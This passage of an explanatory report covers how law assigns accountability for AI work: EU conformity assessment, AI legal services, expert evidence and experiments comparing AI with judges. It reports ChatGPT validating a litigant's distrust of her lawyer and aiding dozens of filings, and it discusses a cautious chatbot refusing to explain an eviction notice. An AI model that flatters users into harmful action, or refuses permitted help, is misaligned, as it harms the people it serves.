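Companies must also certify some of the AI systems they sell. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market.

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare and the courts, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, and no outsider has to approve the result. A developer could therefore supply judges with judgment-drafting software that only it had assessed. An outside assessor, known as a notified body, must check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. Many products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, will also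 need it for the AI inside them.

The provider then issues a signed declaration of conformity, which must give the signer's name and function and identify the company they signed for. By issuing it, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance. A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company pays this fine, so the signer risks less under the Act than an American executive does under Sarbanes-Oxley. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) notes that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028.

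The Act does not prevent a provider from using AI to run the tests. A developer could sign the declaration after having one of its models evaluate another. This would be weak evidence, since models from the same company tend to share errors, but in a self-assessment no outsider has to review it. The arrangement would be harder to defend if a notified body did the assessment, because the body must have competent staff and be independent of the provider, though its staff may also use software.

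In the United States, outside audits of the largest AI developers are based on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to a Reuters report of December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

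Until then the auditors can describe what they find, but they have no common standard to certify it against. The accord also differs from the law on company accounts, in which Congress decided who may audit, created a regulator to inspect the auditors and set penalties for bad work. The AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there, but the plants' auditors had an official certification that they could lose.

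### Rules that reach the tester or the tool

Most of these rules regulate the signatory and the evidence. They prevent an AI system from signing but allow it to do much or all of the testing, if the person or firm that signs can vouch for the result.

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed a rule on the use of "predictive data analytics" in dealings with investors. The proposal was broad enough to cover some uses of spreadsheets, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026). The SEC withdrew it in 2025. It now examines whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties to clients and their duty to supervise staff, as National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* explains. This suggests one reason why regulators prefer to regulate the signatory rather than the tool. A rule about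 a tool has to define it, and the definition may cover too much or soon become outdated.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, shares the SEC's current approach. FinTech Global's *What regulators will expect* quotes Allison Lagosh of the compliance software company Saifr, who says that FINRA's 2026 oversight report applies the existing rules to generative AI without exception and that registered principals (licensed supervisors) remain responsible for the results. One of those rules requires a principal to approve most advertising to retail customers before the firm uses it. AI may write such an advertisement and check it for misleading claims, but may not approve it.

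Britain goes further in specifying who is responsible. According to Noon, the senior manager in charge of part of a financial firm, such as retail lending, is automatically responsible for the AI used there. Regulators can sanction a manager who did not take reasonable steps to oversee it.

Other rules fit the pattern less well. In June 2026 the office that disciplines American tax advisers issued an alert that singles out generative AI. National Law Review's *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance* (2026) reports that advisers must thoroughly review all AI-created text before it goes to a client or the tax authority. British auditors may review less when a tool has tested well, but the alert does not allow this for tax advisers.

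Under the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification, a senior official of each contractor must affirm every year that the company still meets the requirements. If the affirmation is false, the government can sue the company under the False Claims Act for three times its losses, and it need only prove reckless disregard for the truth. This resembles Sarbanes-Oxley with a lower threshold for fault, but the Defense Department also restricts who does the testing. When a contract requires certification by an outside assessor, the assessment team must include at least two individually certified assessors. Software can collect evidence for them but cannot be a member of the team.

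The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, departs furthest from the pattern. It allows banks and other covered firms to use AI to make decisions about customers, but only with data collected through the firm's customer checks. A decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to make the checks stricter or looser, requires "meaningful human intervention". The customer can demand an explanation and challenge the decision, except where the firm has reported a suspicion to the authorities. A bank cannot meet these conditions by having an executive certify once a year that the software works.

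Mike Lubansky of Red Oak, another compliance software company, tells FinTech Global that regulators care less about "whether a human touched every decision" than about whether accountability is built into the process. That fairly describes the rules on audits, but it is wrong for these decisions about bank customers. The rules may differ because mistakes harm different people, who need different remedies. Investors who relied on a bad audit mostly want compensation, which a signatory with money or insurance can provide, while someone wrongly refused a bank account needs a person who can review the case and open the account.

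## Who may give legal advice and expert evidence

In the United States, only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice, with narrow exceptions. Expert witnesses must know their subject but often don't need a licence. Courts also expect experts to answer questions about their opinions, which is difficult if an opinion came from software.

### What counts as practising law

American states define the practice of law differently, but most definitions cover representing someone in court, drafting documents that affect legal rights, and applying the law to a particular person's situation. Anyone may give general information about the law. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed a non-lawyer to keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because the book did not advise any particular reader.

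A chatbot is harder to classify because, like the book, it is available to everyone, but it also answers one person's questions about their own documents, as a lawyer would. A simpler version of the problem arose in Texas in 1999, when a federal court held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from the customer's answers, amounted to practising law. Within months the state legislature exempted such software, provided that it carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

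England and Wales restrict legal advice much less. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court, to authorized people. Anyone may charge for ordinary legal advice. A company could therefore sell an AI legal adviser there without a licence, but would need one to run a client's court case.

### Whom the licence protects

The usual justification for restricting who may give legal advice is that clients cannot tell good advice from bad until it is too late. A will, for example, takes effect only after the client dies, so the client never learns whether it worked. The clearest evidence of harm comes from immigration advice. Some consultants in the United States call themselves *notarios*, a title held by highly trained lawyers in much of Latin America, and file hopeless applications that can get their clients deported.

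Critics think the rule mainly protects lawyers' incomes. They point out that the American Bar Association set up its first committee on unauthorized practice in 1930, early in the Great Depression, and that lawyers' associations later negotiated with banks and estate agents over who could do which work. When the law professor Deborah Rhode studied how states enforced the rule in 1979, only about 2% of the inquiries, investigations and complaints she counted came from a customer and involved a specific injury.

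That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because clients don't complain about bad advice they can't recognize. Comparisons of quality are more useful. In a study of legal aid work in England and Wales published in 2003, Richard Moorhead and colleagues found that advice agencies staffed by non-lawyers generally did better than solicitors, and that specializing in a subject predicted quality better than being a lawyer did. In a 2011 test in England, experts marked wills bought by mystery shoppers, and solicitors' wills failed about as often as those from unlicensed companies.

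The legal aid study suggests that a law licence is not the only control that works. It does not support having no controls, because the non-lawyers in the study worked under government contracts with quality requirements. If other controls can work, a regulator could reasonably require test results for an AI adviser instead of a law degree, especially where the client would otherwise have no adviser.

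### DoNotPay's untested lawyer

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, it promised "ironclad" demand letters, contracts, complaints for small claims courts and challenges to speeding tickets (*DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024). The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it.

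The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order, made final in early 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It also bars DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that it can substitute for a professional service.

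The order treats the robot lawyer like any other product sold with an unproven claim. It does not find that DoNotPay practised law without a licence or stop the company from selling legal documents. An Illinois law firm had made the licensing argument in its own suit against DoNotPay, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that the service had harmed it.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

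The insurer Nippon Life says it can show a loss. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company and agreed never to bring it again. She later came to distrust her lawyer and uploaded his letters to ChatGPT. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the chatbot validated her distrust. She dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the case.

Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, seeking $10.3 million. In its complaint, quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon alleges that Dela Torre filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices with ChatGPT's help, and then used it to start a new lawsuit. Nippon says it spent $300,000 responding to her filings. According to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, it claims that ChatGPT practised law without a licence, interfered with the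 settlement and helped Dela Torre abuse the court process.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts likely words. This is true of the software, but it does not defeat the claim, because Nippon is suing OpenAI, which is a legal person. The harder issue is whether a company gives legal advice when its general-purpose product produces some at the request of a user, here Dela Torre, who chose what to ask and what to file.

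The Stanford article treats the case as a question of product design. It argues that the boundary between legal information and legal practice depends on what a system is built to do, so neither accurate answers nor disclaimers settle whether a system is practicing law. On that view, OpenAI could be at fault even if every case ChatGPT cited was real.

The suit better fits a third purpose of licensing, which is to protect courts and opponents from pointless litigation. It does not fit the purpose of protecting clients, because Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent. A lawyer who filed those motions would have had to sign them and could have faced penalties for frivolous ones. Dela Torre signed them herself, and a court can penalize her too, but she probably cannot repay $300,000.

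### New York's chatbot bill

New York Senate Bill 7263 would make it easier to sue the companies that run chatbots. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains that the bill covers any "substantive" response that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. It applies to law and to the professions licensed under the state's Education Law, including medicine and engineering. A company would be liable if it owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not if it only licenses the underlying technology to someone else.

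People could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. The operator would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but the law firm Dechert notes that this warning would not remove liability. The bill therefore takes the opposite approach from the Texas exemption of 1999.

The bill's summary describes chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but its text also covers a chatbot that says it is software. *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Law opinion article, objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. A cautious company might respond by refusing to explain an eviction notice to a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer. The tenant would lose that help even if the explanation would have been correct, because the bill applies regardless of how good the advice is.

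The bill reached its third reading in the Senate in March 2026, but by July the New York State Senate (2025) listed it in the Rules Committee. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next legislature.

### Garfield.Law

England dealt with the same problem in May 2025, when the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it has allowed to provide regulated legal services. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with a quantum physicist. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims track and may expand into small claims over housing repairs.

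The AI drafts the documents and guides the client through the procedure up to trial. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* lists prices of £2 for a polite reminder to the debtor, £7.50 for a formal letter before action, and £50 for a claim form with the particulars of claim. The client or a human representative still has to speak at the hearing.

The SRA approved the firm on the understanding that the system would not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. This restriction matters little when a customer has merely failed to pay an invoice, but more when the customer has a serious legal defence. The system also may not take any step without the client's approval. That approval does not replace a lawyer's check, because a café owner can confirm that a caterer has not paid a bill but is unlikely to notice that a claim form omits a necessary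 allegation.

Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named, regulated solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. The firm must also carry professional insurance, as other solicitors' firms do. At the launch Young said he was checking every output but planned to check only a sample later. The plan is understandable given the firm's prices, because if a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour, the whole fee for a letter before action pays for three minutes of it.

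Once the firm checks only samples, it will be responsible for many letters that no lawyer has read. This is easier to defend for debt letters than for an audit opinion, because a debtor who receives a mistaken letter can dispute the debt, and a judge decides the claim if the two sides cannot agree.

The SRA has authorised a second AI-based firm, LawFairy, as well as Garfield. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* discusses LawFairy and notes that Utah and Arizona also allow new kinds of technology-based legal provider. These schemes still require a licence but change what the licensed firm has to do itself.

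### Why courts want an expert they can question

An expert witness tells a court what the evidence means, for example whether bad tiling caused a roof to leak. Judges and jurors usually lack the knowledge to check such an opinion, so they rely on the other side's lawyer to ask what the expert examined, which assumptions mattered and what would change the conclusion.

Such questioning can expose how an expert used AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case about a fatal factory explosion in 2020. 3M had hired an engineer to give an opinion on its standard of care. During questioning before the trial, he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The other side called him as a witness at trial. The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, though nobody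 can tell how much the chat history influenced the verdict.

Questioning can also reveal that an expert does not understand the tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules of the American federal courts, collected several examples. In a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed or explain how the program worked. The judge entered the same question into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. The judge then asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the answer was that experts should always verify them.

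Questioning a chatbot is a poor substitute for cross-examination, because the chatbot takes no oath and its explanation of a figure may not match how it produced the figure.

### Invented sources in *Kohls v. Ellison*

An expert's oath also gives a court a reason to reject false evidence even if the expert did not mean to deceive. In 2024 Christopher Kohls and state legislator Mary Franson challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, signed under penalty of perjury.

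The challengers' lawyers could not find one of the studies that Hancock cited. He then admitted that two of the cited articles did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. He explained, according to Government Technology, that he had used ChatGPT to find and summarize research and had typed "cite" in his text as a reminder to add references later. The chatbot apparently treated the word as an instruction and generated references.

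On 10 January 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole declaration. She accepted that Hancock was qualified and that his mistake was innocent, and she did not object to his use of AI for research. Hancock stood by the substance of his opinion, and she was willing to assume that he was right. But she held that including false citations "shatters his credibility", and she did not let the state file a corrected version. She was particularly troubled that he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for a sworn document.

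Provinzino admitted a declaration by the state's other expert and refused to block the law, so the state won at that stage without Hancock's evidence. The exclusion of his evidence came early in the case, when courts apply the evidence rules loosely, and it rested more on his credibility than on any formal test of his methods. Other judges have ruled similarly. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert over invented citations, a month after penalizing the lawyer in the same case for false citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026).

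The case gives mixed support to the accountability argument. The threat of a perjury charge did not make Hancock check his sources, but the judge could hold him responsible because he had signed. She also told lawyers that they may now have to ask their experts about AI. The error was unusually easy to find, since anyone can search for an article. If ChatGPT had misdescribed a real study, the challengers might never have noticed.

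### Proposed Rule 707

Hancock had to explain himself, but a party can avoid such an explanation by offering the AI's output without an expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's testimony will help the court, is based on enough facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that this rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program could report a match without knowing how the program works. The other side could demand proof that the printout is authentic, but that is a lower standard and does not establish that the match is right.

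The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

Of the 59 public comments in the committee's summary, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" could include emails, dashcam videos and pocket watches. The committee's reporter replied that the rule covers only output that amounts to an expert opinion, which a dashcam video does not. The reply is correct, but "machine-generated" was a poor choice of words because so many lawyers misread it.

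Some critics also feared that the rule would invite parties to replace experts with software, while the reporter insisted that it would make AI evidence harder to admit than it is now. Both effects are possible, because the rule would raise the standard, but a party that met it could present an expert opinion to a jury with nobody to cross-examine. The American Civil Liberties Union therefore wanted to require an expert in every case. It pointed out that the documents supporting a police tool often come from the company that sells it.

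The Department of Justice opposed the rule as premature, saying there were only a handful of real examples. It also warned that a ruling on one tool could affect many later cases, which would give parties a reason to fight strategically over it. Other opponents worried about the cost of technical experts, which a large company can afford more easily than an injured worker.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. Under the new text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

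The exception comes closer than the rules on audits or engineering to accepting measured accuracy in place of an accountable person. It would not have helped a party who filed ChatGPT's research summary instead of Hancock's declaration. That party would have needed tests of the system on similar work, and two invented articles in a short document would have been strong evidence that the system was unreliable. Facial recognition would be more likely to qualify, because a laboratory can measure how often it matches the wrong person.

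The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. It consulted outside experts on 15 October 2026, and they struggled to separate AI output from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In the meantime, a witness who cannot explain an AI system may still be able to present its conclusions, unless the judge decides existing rules forbid it.

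## Experiments comparing AI with human judges

Validation tests work for facial recognition because the tester knows who is in each photograph. Most legal disputes have no known correct answer, so researchers usually test an AI judge on a case that human judges have already decided in an experiment, and compare the results.

The best-known comparisons are by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran. They took two experiments that had been run on American federal judges and repeated them with AI models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models are now old, so the results are partly out of date.

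### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. They made four versions of the case by varying two things independently. A deliberately weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic for legally irrelevant reasons.

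Spamann and Klöhn found that the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

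With about eight judges for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), by contrast, 91 students at elite American law schools decided the original case, and their decisions depended strongly on the precedent but not on sympathy.

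Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o under nearly the same conditions. Like the students, it followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. They then tried to make it decide more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

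The summary, which Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The experiment could not establish that, because it examined the outputs of one model, not its internal workings. Posner and Saran's next study gives a reason to doubt the claim.

### A car accident and two states' laws

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a fictitious claim over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judges had to choose which of the two states' laws applied. Courts in Wyoming follow a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Courts in South Dakota use an open standard that favours the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers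 took to be the parties' home state.

| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, but this time sympathy had no detectable effect. The judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard less than half the time. With so few judges, Klerman and Spamann saw "at best weak evidence" that the law influenced the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards.

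In *Silicon Formalism* (early 2026), Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5. According to *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, compared with 52% for the judges. Guessing at random would score about 50%, and so would ignoring the choice-of-law doctrine and always picking the same state, since each state is the right answer in half of the versions. Some judges may have done roughly this, because an earlier version of the paper by Klerman and Spamann reports that many chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

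*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment did, but warns that the word "error" can mislead when the law is a standard. South Dakota's test weighs several connections, including where the injury happened and where the parties live. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, points out that Klerman and Spamann assumed this test requires the law of the parties' home state. A judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident would count as wrong, though the standard may leave room for that choice. GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota versions therefore shows that it agreed with the researchers' reading of the standard. This problem does not arise in the Wyoming versions.

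Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but the other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o, which decided the war crimes appeal in a strictly formalist way, so formalism is not a fixed property of language models. Some of what looks like formalism may simply be the ability to work through a legal problem correctly. GPT-5's training data may also have helped it, because the original experiment was public years before OpenAI released the model.

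### Instructions to follow the law or to do justice

Both of these experiments varied sympathy for a party, which is a crude proxy for justice. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. In six experiments using short written cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments covered about 50,000 decisions in total.

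People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models did not. When the researchers told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The models could evidently recognize an unfair result, but they treated applying the law and doing justice as separate tasks. If a court used such a model, whoever worded the instruction would in effect decide how much mercy every litigant received.

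Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts, perhaps because they used a different case.

Two things that affect human decisions had little effect on the models. One was a requirement to give reasons. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers on human decision-makers, explains that lawyers expect judges who must write reasons to deliberate more and keep closer to the law. A model that already follows the rule can't move much closer to it. But the result also means that a court could not count on a reasons requirement to make an AI judge reconsider a harsh outcome.

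The other was precedent, which seems to contradict the war crimes study, where GPT-4o followed precedent closely. The two findings may be compatible. The war crimes appeal depended on a point that the precedent addressed, whereas earlier cases may have little effect on a model's answer when the model already has a clear rule.

Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes similar behaviour outside court. When a party to a contract faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. Since such cases have no answer key, Katz proposes judging AI decisions on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

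### Whether formalism is a defect

Posner and Saran think the comparison favours the human judges. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's conclusion in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025): "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Human judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must also think professionals judge better than GPT-4o. *Silicon Formalism* leaves open whether language models are becoming better or worse judges than people.

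The argument from the comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. Students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial or assessed a witness, but they may follow precedent well. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) gives the comparison some further support. It found a formalist pattern in eight models, most of which were closer to laypeople than to legal professionals. But resembling laypeople is a defect only where the professionals' answer is better.

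The experiments give little sign that the judges departed from the law for good reasons. The war crimes appeal was about a legal issue, and a defendant's character is normally a matter for sentencing. Judges who let character influence the legal ruling, and then left it out of their reasons, gave the losing side no chance to respond to it. In the accident case, sympathy did not explain the departures. Some judges avoided the damages cap, which could reflect a considered view that caps are unfair. Others favoured the traditional rule about the place of the accident even when the court sat in South Dakota, which looks more like habit.

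But the precedent in the war crimes case was weak, and a judge may be entitled to give such a precedent little weight. GPT-4o's strong reaction to it may itself have been a mistake, because the law does not require judges to treat every precedent as decisive.

Norton, chief judge of a bankruptcy court in Missouri, describes a practice between the two extremes. If the law compels a result that will set a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she may explain in a footnote that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider the rule. A court could similarly instruct an AI system to apply the rule and flag the case for a person whenever the result seems unjust. Katz and Zamir's findings suggest that the models they tested could do each task separately, but it is unknown whether they would flag the right cases.

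The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. AI systems cannot reliably give the real reasons for their decisions. Courts belong to a complex set of institutions that respond to one another and to political pressure. AI systems learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of how judges really decide.

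The war crimes experiment showed that the obstacle about reasons applies to people too. Posner's point about the official story plausibly explains AI formalism, though none of these experiments tested it by changing a model's training data. He said he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" in close cases, where the law could support either side.

He and Saran also doubt that there are many cases in which people want rules applied strictly. That may be true of the cases that reach federal judges, but it seems less true of small claims and official decisions, many of which depend on questions such as whether someone applied within 14 days or earned less than a fixed amount.

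### Consistency

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Other research mostly supports this. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's sentences deviated less from the judges' average than the judges' own sentences did. It concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

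That conclusion depends on using the average as the standard, which the study describes as a minimal benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. Suppose five judges sentence the same burglar to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 years. The average is 5 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that gives every burglar 4 years would be only one year away, closer than three of the five judges. Being close to the average would still help a defendant who would otherwise have faced the judge who gave 11 years, but it doesn't show that the average was fair.

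Some of the disagreement among people about open standards may be worth keeping. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and two computer scientists at Duke University put 25 questions about reasonableness to people and to language models. On 19, the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's, but the shift was extreme on only four. The bigger difference was that the models' answers varied less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, most of the models returned exactly the same number. A court that relied on such answers could treat a question as settled when reasonable people disagree about it.

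Agreement among models also doesn't prove that they represent people well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across different model families, settings and prompts. It also reports data from another study, in which people and three models judged the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The models' answers were about 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, and the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from it. On that task, a model represented the public about as well as one person picked at random.

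Some researchers dispute that the models are stable. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes experiments by a doctoral student, Chen, who tested whether popular models could serve as the "ordinary reader" whose understanding courts use to interpret a text. Chen concluded that the models are less consistent than many people assume. Consistency under rewording matters most in court, because litigants describe the same dispute in different words.

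A system can be consistent and still be biased. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models found defendants guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for human participants. Both groups were biased against White defendants. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the alleged crime sooner, which had little effect on people. So the fact that GPT-4o was not swayed by a sympathetic war criminal is poor evidence that AI systems ignore all legally irrelevant factors.

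### What a written case leaves out

The two experiments that Posner and Saran repeated cover one appeal and one car accident. Running a model thousands of times on the same accident measures precisely how it handles that accident, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a dispute over custody or a leaking roof.

The facts in both experiments were also already settled, whereas the judge in the roof case might first have to decide whether to believe the builder. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) argues that AI systems cannot effectively replace judges, partly because judging includes finding facts and dealing with people. The experiments cannot test that argument because they have no witnesses. They also did not vary the quality of the lawyers' arguments. Better advocacy can sway an AI judge, a weakness that *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026)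 examines.

The setting may also have made the human judges look worse than they are. They had less than an hour, and federal judges normally have law clerks to research technical questions such as which state's law applies. Nobody would go to prison or lose money because of their answers, and no higher court would review them. Klerman and Spamann's results suggest that the law only weakly constrains judges who face neither appeals nor public scrutiny. Judges in real courts face both, so 52% is not an estimate of how often American judges get the law right.

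### Newer models and real criminal cases

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with newer models, but it takes a different approach. It uses 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. It replaces people's names with false ones and withholds the outcome. Given this material and a set of possibly relevant statutes and precedents, a system had to choose the charge, the outcome and the sentence.

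For every case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One gave the court's actual decision, one applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and one argued from the story on legal grounds the record did not support. For 128 of the cases, the researchers checked which of the three judgments each system's outcome was closest to.

| Model | Court's decision | Rigid judgment | Unsupported judgment |
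|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models still lean towards formalism, but only in the small share of cases where they differ from the court. Gemini's lean is small enough to be due to chance. The three models with downloadable weights err in the opposite direction, which again suggests that weaker models are less formalist because they are worse at law. The commercial models may also look less rigid here because the earlier experiments used cases designed so that the law and sympathy favoured different outcomes. In most criminal cases, a court can reach a sensible result within the statute.

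When Tu and colleagues replaced the recorded audio with written descriptions, the average score of their system, built on the Qwen model, fell by 24 percentage points, more than twice the effect of removing any other component. Tests that use only a written summary may therefore miss much of what makes a real case difficult.

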